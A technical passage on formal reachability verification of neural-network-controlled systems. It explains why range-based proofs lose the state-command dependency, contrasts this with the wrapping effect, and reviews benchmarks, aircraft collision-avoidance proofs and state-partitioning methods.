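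### A two-variable example

Jafarpour and colleagues show the effect of keeping different amounts of the feedback in a plant with two state variables:

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂

ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u

The controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂ is linear rather than a trained network, so its exact range on a box is easy to compute and there is no range slack. The plant returns to the origin even when u = 0, and the controller makes it return faster.

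They ask which boxes around the origin are invariant, meaning that a state that starts in the box never leaves it. Let the box contain the states with |x₁| ≤ ξ₁ and |x₂| ≤ ξ₂, where both half-widths are positive. The box is invariant if the state never moves outward at any of the four sides. By symmetry, checking the right and top sides is enough.

On the right side, x₁ = ξ₁ and ẋ₁ = −2ξ₁ + x₂. This is at most −2ξ₁ + ξ₂, so the state does not move outward there if ξ₁/ξ₂ is at least 1/2. The command u does not appear in this equation, so this condition is the same however the analysis treats the controller, unlike the condition at the top, where x₂ = ξ₂.

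The first approach uses only the range of u over the whole box. At the midpoint of the top side, (0, ξ₂), the true command is −3ξ₂, which pushes the state inward. At the opposite point, (0, −ξ₂), the command is 3ξ₂, so the range includes this value. If the adversary applies it at the top, then ẋ₂ = −2ξ₂ + 3ξ₂ = ξ₂ > 0, and the state leaves the box. This happens for any ξ₁ and ξ₂, so the range alone cannot certify any box.

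The second approach, which Jafarpour and colleagues call interconnection-based, computes a separate range for each side of the box. On the top side x₂ is fixed at ξ₂, so u = −3x₁ − 3ξ₂, which is at most 3ξ₁ − 3ξ₂. The analysis still lets x₁ vary independently in the plant and the controller, so its upper bound on ẋ₂ is ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ + 3ξ₁ − 3ξ₂ = 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂. This bound is not positive if ξ₁/ξ₂ is at most 5/4, so the approach certifies every box whose ratio lies between 1/2 and 5/4.

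The third, interaction-based approach substitutes the controller's formula into the plant, which gives ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 5x₂. The largest value of ẋ₂ on the top edge of the box is now 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂, so the approach certifies ratios ξ₁/ξ₂ from 1/2 to 5/2. No other boxes are invariant. For larger ratios, the actual state leaves through the corner (−ξ₁, ξ₂), and for smaller ones it leaves through the right side.

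The same arithmetic that gives the growth factors explains the difference between the last two approaches. In the equation for ẋ₂, x₁ has a coefficient of 1 from the plant and −3 from the controller. These sum to −2, but if the two copies of x₁ vary independently, their effects can add up to 4.

For comparison, without a controller (u = 0), the largest value of ẋ₂ at the top of the box is ξ₁ − 2ξ₂, so boxes with ξ₁/ξ₂ between 1/2 and 2 are invariant.

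| Analysis | Ratios ξ₁/ξ₂ it certifies |
|---|---|
| Plant without a controller | 1/2 to 2 |
| With controller: one range for the whole box | none |
| With controller: a range for each side | 1/2 to 5/4 |
| With controller: formula substituted into the plant | 1/2 to 5/2 |

Adding the controller makes more boxes invariant, but an engineer who knew only the controller's output range could not certify any box, even those that are invariant without the controller.

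A similar ordering holds for trained networks. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, build three methods from CROWN's linear bounds. The coarsest uses the command range over the whole box, the middle one evaluates the same linear bounds separately on each side, and the finest computes new linear bounds for each side. They prove that for ReLU networks the finest method's sets lie inside the middle one's, which lie inside the coarsest's. The coarsest and middle methods both run CROWN once per integration step, so the middle one retains some of the feedback without extra runs. The finest runs CROWN twice for each state variable at every step.

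### Dependency loss and the wrapping effect

Dependency loss is a case of the dependency problem, which also loosens the bounds from interval propagation inside a network. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives the example x/(1 + x) for x between 1 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives [1/3, 1], but rewriting the expression as 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x occurs only once, gives the true range, [1/2, 2/3]. In the cart example, the next state, x + N(x), also contains x twice, but it is harder to rewrite because the second x is inside the network.

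The wrapping effect is a different error, which arises when a verifier encloses a tilted or curved set in a simpler shape at each step. Neher and colleagues rotate a square with sides of length √2 by 45 degrees, so that its corners lie at (0, 0), (1, −1), (2, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest upright box around it is [0, 2] × [−1, 1], which is wider by a factor of √2 and has twice the area. The box is larger because it cannot represent a tilted square. The interval for each coordinate is exact, and they note that dependency is not the cause.

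One such enclosure adds limited error, but if a verifier starts each step from the previous box, the box grows by the same factor every time. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) calculates this growth for the system ẋ = y, ẏ = −x, which rotates every state around the origin at a constant rate. The true set starts as a square of width 0.1 and rotates without changing size. If a verifier draws a new enclosing box after every 45 degrees, the box's width after one revolution is 0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6. Smaller steps increase the total growth. For a rotation by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, the factor is cos θ + sin θ, and as the steps shrink, the growth over one revolution approaches e^{2π}, or about 535. This system has no controller, so none of the growth comes from pairing states with the wrong commands.

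*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives a general condition for systems of the form x_{n+1} = Ax_n + b, where A is a matrix. The true values converge if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. But the widths of the computed intervals diverge if the spectral radius of |A|, which is A with each entry replaced by its absolute value, is above 1. One example is a signal filter in which each value is 1.8 times the previous value, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus an input. The spectral radius is 0.949 for A and 2.208 for |A|. In simulation the filter settles near 14, but the computed interval is 117 wide after 10 iterations and about 10³³ wide after 100.

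### Removing one error at a time

A slightly more realistic cart shows that the two errors need different remedies. The state consists of a position p and a speed v, and the command changes the speed:

p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t

v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t

The controller is u = −0.5p − v, and p and v both start between −1 and 1. Substituting the controller into the second equation gives v_{t+1} = −0.5p_t. After four steps, every state is exactly −1/4 times its starting value, so the true set of states is a square a quarter as wide as the original.

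A verifier can keep or drop the controller's formula, and at each step it can keep the exact shape of the state set or replace it with an enclosing box. The table shows the half-widths after four steps for each combination.

| Link between state and command | Shape of the state set | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula kept | Exact | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Formula kept | Re-boxed at each step | 4.75 | 1.75 |
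| Range only | Exact | 24.75 | 33.75 |
| Range only | Re-boxed at each step | 24.75 | 33.75 |

The second row shows only the wrapping effect, and the third shows only dependency loss. Either error alone makes a shrinking set appear to grow. If the analysis uses only the controller's output range, exact shapes give the same half-widths as boxes. This is because the controller with the opposite sign, u = 0.5p + v, has the same range on any set symmetric about the origin. That controller would take the cart from (1, 1) to (24.75, 33.75) in four steps, so every sound range-based set must include that point.

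One established remedy for wrapping is to use boxes that rotate with the set instead of upright ones. Another, which Revol tests, is to compute several steps as a single map and enclose only the result. For this cart, the four-step map multiplies every state by −1/4, so a box around the result is exact. But a verifier needs the controller's formula to work out the four-step map, and a range-based method has already discarded that formula.

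### Which error do researchers blame?

Dutta and colleagues attribute the failure of range-based proofs to the wrapping effect. When they combined Sherlock with Flow*, a tool that encloses the motion of a plant, the combination broke down after two control steps on Tora, a system with a rotating mass. Huang and colleagues instead blame the loss of dependencies between the state variables, and conclude that a verifier needs the input-output mapping as well as the output range. Wang and colleagues say the primary reason is the missing interaction between controller and plant. They add that the early attempts computed their ranges with plain interval arithmetic, and that newer, tighter range tools might improve the results. Such tools would reduce range slack. The adversary of Jafarpour and colleagues and Everett's objection to applying extreme commands everywhere both describe dependency loss.

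Some of this disagreement is about what "wrapping" means. Revol, following Lohner, defines it as any overestimation caused by enclosing a set in one with a given simple structure. The rectangle of all state-command pairs is a simple enclosure of the network's graph, so dependency loss is also wrapping by this definition. Dutta and colleagues' own remedy replaces the range with a polynomial in the state, which restores the command's dependence on the state. Under the narrower definition of wrapping, this remedy addresses dependency loss.

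A comparison by Everett comes close to isolating the cause. The plant is a double integrator, which like the last cart has a position, a speed and a command that changes the speed. The network has two hidden layers of five neurons. Two of the methods tested start from CROWN's linear bounds on the network. The first converts them into a command range before turning to the plant. The second keeps them as functions of the state, which preserves the link between state and command, and combines them with the plant equations. Everett measures error as the excess area of the computed box relative to the smallest box around simulated states. The error was 654,556 for the first method and 1,590 for the second, about 400 times smaller. The second method took no more computation, running in 0.017 seconds compared with 0.023 for the first. Its remaining error is still large because linear bounds are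 themselves loose and the method encloses the states in a box at every step.

Researchers also disagree about which tools count as range-based. Wang and colleagues put CORA and JuliaReach in the range group, but Jafarpour and colleagues list JuliaReach among the tools that approximate the controller as a function, and Akinwande and colleagues count CORA among those that unify their models of plant and controller. Wang and colleagues apply a strict test, placing a tool in the range group unless it expresses the reachable states as a function of the initial state. A tool that fails this test can still keep some link between the current state and the command, so its classification does not show that it loses the full dependency lost in the cart examples.

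## What happened when range-based proofs were tried on benchmark systems?

The cart examples isolate dependency loss, but they are tiny and their controllers are linear. Researchers have also tried range-based proofs on harder systems with trained networks. In 2019, Dutta and colleagues compared two descriptions of the controller, using Flow* for the plant in both cases. One description was the controller's output range, and the other was a polynomial in the state with an error bound.

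### The Tora experiment

Their main example is Tora, short for "translational oscillations by a rotational actuator". A cart slides on a frictionless surface, and a spring connects it to a wall. Inside the cart, a motor swings a weight on an arm, and the controller has to bring the cart to rest by moving the weight. The state consists of the cart's position x₁ and speed x₂, and the arm's angle x₃ and rotation speed x₄:

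ẋ₁ = x₂

ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃)

ẋ₃ = x₄

ẋ₄ = u

The controller is a ReLU network with three hidden layers and 300 neurons in total, and it updates the command u once per second. The starting box is only 0.01 wide in each variable. The task was to enclose every state the loop can reach in 20 seconds, or 20 control steps.

In the range-based run, Flow* received the output range that Sherlock computed at each control step. After two control steps, the enclosure had grown so large that Flow* could not continue. In the other run, Flow* received the polynomial instead of the range. It ran for more than 20 control steps, and its enclosure stayed close to simulated runs of the system.

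Dutta and colleagues then tested the polynomial method on a harder version of the problem, with a starting box ten times as wide in every variable. This box contains the small one and has 10,000 times its volume. The method still completed all 20 steps, in 36.7 seconds.

### Ten systems, ten failures

The larger Tora problem is benchmark 9 in a set of ten. The networks in this set imitate model predictive controllers, which choose each command by solving an optimisation problem over the next stretch of time. Each benchmark also allows a small disturbance that varies over time. The last column below gives the polynomial method's running time.

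| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons | Control steps | Widest side of starting box | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56 | 30 | 0.4 | 6.5 s |
| 2 | 2 | 156 | 50 | 0.2 | 46.0 s |
| 3 | 2 | 56 | 100 | 0.1 | 40.4 s |
| 4 | 3 | 156 | 50 | 0.1 | 21.8 s |
| 5 | 3 | 156 | 50 | 0.1 | 19.5 s |
| 6 | 3 | 106 | 50 | 0.05 | 15.3 s |
| 7 | 3 | 500 | 20 | 0.1 | 57.4 s |
| 8 | 4 | 106 | 25 | 0.1 | 13.1 s |
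| 9 (Tora) | 4 | 300 | 20 | 0.1 | 36.7 s |
| 10 (unicycle) | 4 | 500 | 50 | 0.05 | 1,081 s |

The polynomial method finished all ten. The combination of Flow* and Sherlock worked on none of them.

The polynomials did not have to be very accurate. On benchmark 1, the analysis finished all 30 steps even though the bound on the difference between the polynomial and the network reached 0.66. This fits the argument that a rough model that links the network's output to the state can be more useful than a precise output range without that link.

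For each benchmark, the results table marks the range-based run with only a cross where the running time would be, so it does not show how many steps the tools completed or how large the sets became. The table's caption calls these runs "simple interval propagation" but then describes them as a direct combination of Flow* and Sherlock. The difference matters because interval propagation can add much more range slack than Sherlock. The main text mentions only the combination with Sherlock, so the runs probably used that.

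The people who ran the comparison were also proposing the polynomial method, so they might have been less careful with the alternative. But they had helped write both Flow* and Sherlock, so unfamiliarity with the tools is unlikely to explain the ten failures.

### Are the benchmarks really safe?

A failed proof indicates conservatism only if the safety claim is true. Unlike simulations, a sound proof by another method can show that it is true, as long as it covers the same plant, controller, starting set and time horizon.

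Dutta and colleagues set out to prove that every state variable stays between −2 and 2 for the whole horizon. This claim is false from the start for benchmark 10, a simple model of a car, because x₁ starts near 9.5, x₂ near −4.5 and x₃ near 2.1. No method could have proved it, so the range-based failure on this benchmark is not evidence that the approach misses valid safety proofs. In the 2026 competition, Sasaki and colleagues use the same starting box but require the car to reach a small region around the origin within 10 seconds.

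The other nine benchmarks do start inside the safe range. Since the polynomial method is sound, the claim is true for any benchmark whose computed sets stay between −2 and 2 throughout. But the 2019 paper is better evidence that the ten analyses finished than that these nine systems are safe, because it presents the sets as plots, and its results table lists running times rather than final bounds or verdicts. For Tora, it also gives one set in numbers, 0.1 seconds after the start, which is well inside the range. A reader has to check the remaining 19.9 seconds by eye.

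Tora with the larger starting box has since become a standard test. The 2026 competition uses the same box, one-second control period and requirement to stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds, so later tools can check the claim independently.

Comparing the two methods' enclosures can show that the range-based sets are loose, even where safety is uncertain. The true reachable set lies inside the polynomial method's enclosure, so if that enclosure stays small while the range-based one grows until the tool aborts, most of the range-based set must be excess. This argument also applies to benchmark 10 because it doesn't depend on which states are unsafe.

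A more precise check bounds the reachable set from inside as well as outside. The tool that Goubault and Putot present in *RINO* computes the usual outer approximation and also an inner one, which contains only values that the system certainly reaches. If the inner approximation extends into the unsafe region, the system is unsafe. If the two approximations nearly match, the outer one cannot be very conservative.

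RINO handles networks with smooth activation functions, so Goubault and Putot tested it on a version of Tora with a different controller, a network with three layers of 20 neurons. After five seconds, the outer interval for the cart's position was [0.0225, 0.0483] and the inner interval was [0.0291, 0.0418]. The true interval lies between them, so the outer interval is at most about twice as wide as the true one. For the arm's angle and rotation speed, the inner approximation was empty, which gives no information. In a car-following problem, the outer interval for the rear car's position was 1.14 wide and the inner interval 0.84, so the outer interval was at most 36% too wide. Similar bounds for the 2019 benchmarks would show how much each method overestimates, without relying on plots or simulations.

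### Does one pairing of tools speak for the whole approach?

Dutta and colleagues conclude that a verifier must approximate the network's function, not just its set of outputs, to avoid the runaway growth. Ten failures of one pair of tools are not enough to show this, because another plant tool might have kept its sets smaller, or another range tool might have worked better with Flow*.

The polynomial they published for Tora allows a rough test of these possibilities. On the larger starting box, it is almost exactly

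u = 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

and the network's output differs from the full polynomial by at most 0.018. Suppose that the controller followed this formula everywhere, and ignore the arm's weak effect on the cart. The command is constant during each one-second step, so the rotation speed changes from x₄ to x₄ + u. The plant contributes 1 to the coefficient of x₄ and the controller contributes −2.1. In the real loop these partly cancel, leaving −1.1. A range-based method has to allow for them adding up to 3.1.

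The table gives the width of the set of possible rotation speeds when the system starts in the small box. Both columns assume exact output ranges, exact plant motion and no enclosing boxes.

| Control step | Formula kept | Range only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 10.6 |

The safe range from −2 to 2 is 4 wide, so by the fifth step the range-based set is too wide to fit inside it. In this simplified system, no sound method that uses only the output range and doesn't divide the set could prove safety for 20 steps.

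The simplified system does not explain why Flow* and Sherlock broke down as early as the second step, when the ideal range-based set is only 0.21 wide. The real network may react more strongly in other parts of the state space, or the tools may have added errors of their own. The formula is only a fit near the starting box, and the simplified loop is slightly unstable, with a true set that eventually grows by about 12% per step. The exact step of the breakdown may therefore depend on the tools, but dependency loss predicts a breakdown well before step 20.

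Some evidence also comes from NNV, a verifier that Jafarpour and colleagues class as range-based. It can represent a network's outputs with more detailed shapes than intervals, and it uses other software, including CORA, for the plant. Goubault and Putot quote the paper on Verisig 2.0, a competing tool, which reports that NNV could not verify any of the properties in that paper because its approximation error was too high. They add that later improvements to NNV's internal solvers should qualify this statement.

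NNV's failures are only partly independent of the 2019 results. Goubault and Putot took most of their test problems from the Verisig 2.0 paper, and six of their plants have the same equations as plants in the 2019 benchmark set, apart from the disturbances, though the controllers and some of the starting boxes differ. The second set of tools therefore probably failed on many of the same plants. Those failures are good evidence against blaming Flow* or Sherlock, but weaker evidence about other kinds of systems.

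Methods that keep the mapping can fail too. Dutta and colleagues warn that their method can have trouble with large starting sets, where a polynomial fits the network poorly or needs a high degree. It can also fail when nearby runs of the system move apart before they come together again.

### The bicycle model

Jafarpour and colleagues compared a range-based method with their own methods on a bicycle model, which represents a vehicle with one front and one rear wheel. The state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. A neural network sets the driving force and the angle of the front wheel. It has two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and imitates a controller that drives the vehicle to the origin while avoiding a circular obstacle of radius 2, centred at (4, 4).

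The vehicle starts near (8, 7) with a speed of about 2, heading down and to the left. The starting box is 0.1 wide in each position coordinate and 0.02 wide in heading and speed. The comparison covers the first 1.5 seconds. If the vehicle kept its initial speed and heading, it would finish about half a unit from the obstacle, so even a moderately loose enclosure could touch the obstacle.

All the methods used bounds on the network from CROWN, but they kept different amounts of the feedback:

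- The range-based method was the fastest, and Jafarpour and colleagues describe its accuracy as low.
- The interconnection-based method, which computes a separate command range for each side of the state box, was more accurate and only slightly slower.
- The interaction-based method, which combines linear bounds on the network with bounds on the plant's derivatives, was notably slower. It was more accurate than the interconnection-based method at first, but its accuracy declined over longer horizons as the derivative bounds became looser.

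The interaction-based result shows that preserving the link between state and command is not enough if the bounds on the plant are poor. A refined version with tighter derivative bounds was significantly more accurate and took little extra time. Running both of the more careful methods and keeping only the overlap of their bounds gave tighter results than either method alone.

This experiment compares tightness and speed but does not prove safety. It uses Euler's method, which only approximates the vehicle's continuous motion by moving the state forward in straight steps of 0.125 seconds.

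In an earlier test with the same vehicle equations, Jafarpour and colleagues compared their three CROWN-based methods, the coarsest of which is range-based. They started from a box 0.2 wide in each position coordinate and divided the state set into 16 parts at each control step. The range-based method still produced much larger boxes than the other two. The middle method took about as long as the range-based one and produced boxes close in size to those of the finest method, which took much longer.

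### Results that favour ranges

Range-based methods have had some success on benchmark problems, but their clearest advantage in these tests is speed. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), from the same yearly competition, mentions speed-ups of up to a factor of ten, for example for NNV on Tora with two smaller controllers. According to Sasaki and colleagues, each of these controllers has three hidden layers of 20 neurons and updates its command every 0.5 seconds. The starting box is 0.02 to 0.03 wide, and the system must reach a target region within five seconds.

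The speed-up suggests that NNV could complete the analysis over ten control steps, five times as many as Flow* and Sherlock completed on the original Tora problem. If NNV counts as range-based, this favours range-based analysis. But the comparison is indirect, because the controllers, starting boxes and control periods differ. NNV's control period was shorter, so its ten steps cover only five seconds of motion. NNV did not take part in the 2026 competition.

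JuliaReach may be another example, since Wang and colleagues class it as range-based, though Jafarpour and colleagues do not. Jafarpour and colleagues compared its running times with those of POLAR, which propagates polynomials with error bounds through the network, and their own tool, ReachMM:

| Problem | ReachMM | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | 0.40 s | 1.39 s | 0.26 s |
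| Spacecraft docking | 0.24 s | 43.7 s | not attempted |
| Tora, reaching a target | 5.59 s | 0.14 s | 0.69 s |

JuliaReach was the fastest tool on the car-following problem but about five times slower than POLAR on Tora. If Wang and colleagues were right to classify JuliaReach as range-based, a range-based tool beat a polynomial one on a realistic safety problem; otherwise, we can learn little about ranges from the result.

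ReachMM's own results more clearly support a partial use of ranges. On the car-following and docking problems, ReachMM used the interconnection-based method, which Jafarpour and colleagues call "semi-input-output" because it still works with command ranges. The method verified the car-following claim over 50 control steps and the docking claim over 40, and on docking it was about 180 times faster than POLAR.

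For Tora, ReachMM had to combine the interconnection-based and interaction-based methods and also track the sum and difference of the cart's position and speed, which help describe a tilted set. Jafarpour and colleagues report that they could not verify the remaining benchmarks in that year's competition because the horizons were long and too much excess built up in the computed sets.

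## Can dividing the states into small cells make up for the loss?

A range-based method loses less on a small set of states, because the network's commands vary less there. Partitioning therefore divides the states into cells and computes a separate output range for each one. The analysis then pairs the states in a cell only with commands that the network gives somewhere in that cell. For the controller −0.5x on [−1, 1], a single output range allows a rectangle of state-command pairs with an area of 2. With N equal cells, the allowed pairs form N small rectangles along the controller's graph, with a total area of 2/N.

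### How many cells the cart needs

In the one-variable cart example, x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t with u = −0.5x, the undivided interval grows by half at each step and touches the unsafe states at step 2. Now suppose the verifier divides the interval [−r, r] into N equal cells. Each cell has a half-width of r/N, and the outermost cell has its centre at r(1 − 1/N). In one step the centre moves halfway to zero, while the cell's half-width grows by a factor of 1.5. The farthest computed state is then

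0.5r(1 − 1/N) + 1.5r/N = r(0.5 + 1/N).

If the verifier joins the results and divides them again into N cells at every step, the set's growth factor is 0.5 + 1/N. The set stays the same size with two cells and shrinks with three.

If the verifier divides the interval only at the start, each cell keeps growing by half. Starting from [−1, 1], the half-width after t steps is

0.5^t (1 − 1/N) + 1.5^t / N.

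| Cells | Growth factor, divided at every step | Step at which the set touches the unsafe states, divided only at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 19 |

Dividing the initial states into 100 cells only postpones the failure from step 2 to step 14. A proof over 50 steps would need about 320 million cells, even though the system has only one state variable.

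For a general plant x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t with u = kx, dividing at every step gives a growth factor of

|a + bk| + (|a| + |bk| − |a + bk|)/N.

The first term is the true factor, and the second is the dependency loss divided by the number of cells. Loops that settle slowly need more cells, because their true factor is already close to 1. With a = 1.2 and bk = −0.3, for example, the true factor is 0.9, and the verifier needs six cells to keep the set from growing and seven to shrink it.

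### Cells in two dimensions

With n state variables, dividing each axis into N intervals gives Nⁿ cells. The verifier also needs a rule for handling the cells after each step. This rule matters for the cart with a position and a speed, whose true half-widths after four steps are both 0.25.

| Method | Cells | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 1 | 24.75 | 33.75 |
| Boxed and divided again at every step | 100 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
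| Boxed and divided again at every step | 10,000 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Divided only at the start | 100 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Divided only at the start | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Drawing a new box around all the cells brings back the wrapping effect. As the number of cells grows, the half-widths approach 4.75 and 1.75, the half-widths found by a verifier that keeps the controller's formula but draws a box around the set at each step. Dividing only at the start avoids this, because the verifier never merges the cells. But each cell at least doubles in width at every step, so the method fails over longer horizons.

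A fixed grid avoids both problems. The verifier divides the state space into cells once and stores the reachable set as a list of occupied cells. After each step, it marks every cell that overlaps the computed next states. The occupied cells can follow the shape of a tilted or curved set, and each cell stays the same size. But the grid adds a rounding error, because the verifier treats a whole cell as reachable even if the next states overlap only a corner of it.

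Suppose the one-variable cart starts in [−1, 1] and the grid has cells 0.1 wide. The occupied cells extend to 0.6 after one step, then to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 (ignoring cells that the next states touch only at an edge), and then stop shrinking. In the cell from 0.1 to 0.2, the commands lie between −0.1 and −0.05, so the computed next states run from 0 to 0.15 and overlap the same cell. The real cart keeps moving towards zero, but the method cannot show this. However, once the list of occupied cells repeats, it stays the same at every later step, so the safety proof covers unlimited time.

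### Proofs for aircraft advisories

Julian and Kochenderfer used a grid like this for the mountain car. They divided any cell that overlapped its own next states, and repeated this until no cell did. This produced small cells where the car moves slowly, such as the part of the hill where its engine can barely overcome gravity. The verifier ReluVal found the possible actions in every cell in 73 seconds, while Reluplex took almost 16 hours. Computing the reachable sets from these results took a few seconds.

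The remaining error was noticeable. With a disturbance added to the car's acceleration command, the analysis could prove that the car reaches the top for disturbances of up to 0.25. In simulations with worst-case disturbances, the car reached the top for anything below 0.5.

In the same work, Julian and Kochenderfer verified VerticalCAS, a simplified aircraft collision avoidance system based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X. Once a second, one of nine small networks gives the pilot an advisory, such as "do not climb". The previous advisory determines which network is used. Each network's inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states into 3.65 million cells, and Reluplex took 175 CPU-hours to find the possible advisories in each one. They proved that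 the two aircraft would be at least 100 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot reacts immediately and stays within set acceleration limits.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, extended the proof to unlimited time. They used a finer grid of 653,600 cells for each of the nine networks, but ReluVal analysed them all in 5.54 CPU-hours. The list of occupied cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation. The proof still held when they let the pilot's acceleration deviate from the assumed values by 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6.

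They also verified HorizontalCAS, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its grid covers the intruder's position in two coordinates and its relative heading:

| System | Networks | Cells per network | Queries | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | 9 | 653,600 | 52.5 million | 5.54 |
| HorizontalCAS | 40 | 74.1 million | 14.8 billion | 227 |

The HorizontalCAS proof also covers unlimited time, but only when the aircraft fly at constant speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, the intruder does not turn, and the pilot follows each advised turn rate exactly. The proof failed when turn rates could differ slightly from those advised. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained more cautious networks, which issue advisories more often, and proved them safe with deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because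 the over-approximation included intruder positions closer than a real intruder could reach.

Two features make these systems well suited to partitioning. First, the controller chooses from a short list of advisories, so a cell with only one possible advisory has no dependency loss. Second, Julian and Kochenderfer bound a combination of variables as well as each variable separately. In VerticalCAS, the pilot's acceleration a changes both the relative altitude h and the climb rate v:

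h′ = h − v − a/2

v′ = v + a

The acceleration cancels in the sum 2h′ + v′, which equals 2h − v. Bounding this sum rules out many pairs of altitude and climb rate that a box would allow.

### When cells reduce only the range slack

Dividing the network's inputs does not reduce dependency loss if the verifier then merges the output ranges. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, propagate intervals through the network cell by cell, then merge the results into one set of commands and apply it to the whole set of states. For the one-variable cart, the merged range would be [−0.5, 0.5] for any number of cells, so the growth factor would stay at 1.5.

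Dividing the states into cells does reduce range slack, which can be large with interval propagation. Researchers tested the method on a plant with two state variables and a neural network controller with five hidden neurons. The network has two inputs, a measurement of the plant and an external reference signal. Dividing each input range into 20 parts instead of 5, for 400 cells instead of 25, gave visibly tighter sets. They proved that the system avoids an unsafe box from time 0 to time 10.

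The plant in this example would settle even without a controller, since its eigenvalues are about 0.46 and −0.64, so the proof does not need to show that feedback stabilizes it. Xiang and Johnson give no running time for the closed loop. For a separate network with seven hidden neurons, bounding the outputs took 0.06 seconds with 100 cells and 0.38 seconds with 2,500.

### Splitting cells only where they grow

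A uniform grid spends as much effort on cells that shrink by themselves as on cells that grow quickly. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split cells during the analysis instead. At each control step, their algorithm does the following for every cell:

1. Bound the network's output on the cell with CROWN.
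2. Follow the cell through a small part of the control step, such as the first tenth, and measure how much its width changes.
3. Use this rate to predict the width at the end of the step.
4. If the prediction exceeds a chosen limit, go back to the start of the step and halve the cell along every axis, which gives 2ⁿ smaller cells.
5. Otherwise, follow the cell to the end of the step.

The user sets a maximum number of successive splits and can also choose to stop computing new network bounds after fewer splits. The smallest cells then reuse the bounds of the larger cell they came from, which saves time because the network analysis is usually the slowest part.

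Harapanahalli and colleagues support the approach with a bound on the error. If the network acts continuously and there are no disturbances, the distance from a true state to the edges of its computed box after time t is at most

e^{ct} W + (ℓ/c)(e^{ct} − 1)E.

Here W is the initial distance, E is the largest error in the network bounds, ℓ is the plant's sensitivity to the command, and c is the rate at which the boxes expand. Smaller cells reduce W, and recomputing the network bounds on them reduces E. The rate c is provably at most the plant's own expansion rate plus ℓ times the sensitivity of the network bounds. This bound adds the two terms even when the controller counteracts the plant, as with |a| and |bk| in the cart example.

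They tested the algorithm over five control steps on the bicycle model, which has four state variables. Splitting twice gives up to 256 cells. The volume is that of the smallest box around the final set.

| Most cells with their own network bounds | Splitting | Time | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | uniform | 1.85 s | 1.99 |
| 16 | adaptive | 1.58 s | 1.69 |
| 256 | uniform | 4.27 s | 0.80 |
| 256 | adaptive | 3.33 s | 0.79 |

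Adaptive splitting took 14% to 22% less time than uniform splitting and gave a volume 2% to 15% smaller. Computing network bounds on more cells reduced the volume much more, by over half. On a double integrator with two state variables, also over five steps, the adaptive method took 0.83 seconds and gave an area of 0.0075, while the uniform version took 1.47 seconds and gave 0.0090. The adaptive method was also faster and tighter than ReachLP, a method for linear plants.

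Halving every axis becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Halving each axis once produces 16 cells for the bicycle model but 4,096 for a quadrotor with twelve variables. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, halve only one variable at a time. They train a second network to generate the camera image for each state, because their controllers take images as input. Their proofs apply to this network rather than to the real camera. The method is range-based because it bounds the controller's actions on each box and passes these bounds to the plant.

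Geng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of undecided cells. A mixed cell contains some starting states that satisfy the safety claim and some that violate it, so no verifier can give one verdict for the whole cell, however tight its bounds. They split mixed cells near the estimated boundary between the satisfying and violating states. In a loose cell, every state has the same true verdict, but the bounds are too wide to prove it. They split loose cells along the variable that most changes the controller's actions in simulation. On CartPole, a pole-balancing problem with four state variables, this method left 8.18% of the starting set undecided, compared with 21.88% when they halved cells along every variable within the same time budget.

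### How many state variables are affordable?

Graphics processors have made partitioning much faster. The interval analysis tool *immrax* (2024) took less than ten times as long to analyse 625 starting cells for the bicycle model on a graphics processor as it took to analyse one cell on an ordinary processor. CROWN-Reach, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, also splits the state space and analyses the parts in parallel.

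*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a median of 6.27 million cells per second for networks on their own, measured on stability properties of a quadrotor controller. The table uses this speed to estimate the time needed to bound a network once on every cell of a grid. The estimate leaves out the plant analysis and assumes a network of similar size.

| State variables | Cells, 10 per axis | Time | Cells, 400 per axis | Time |
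|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | under 0.001 s | 160,000 | 0.03 s |
| 3 | 1,000 | under 0.001 s | 64 million | 10 s |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.002 s | 26 billion | 1.1 hours |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.2 s | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 21 years |
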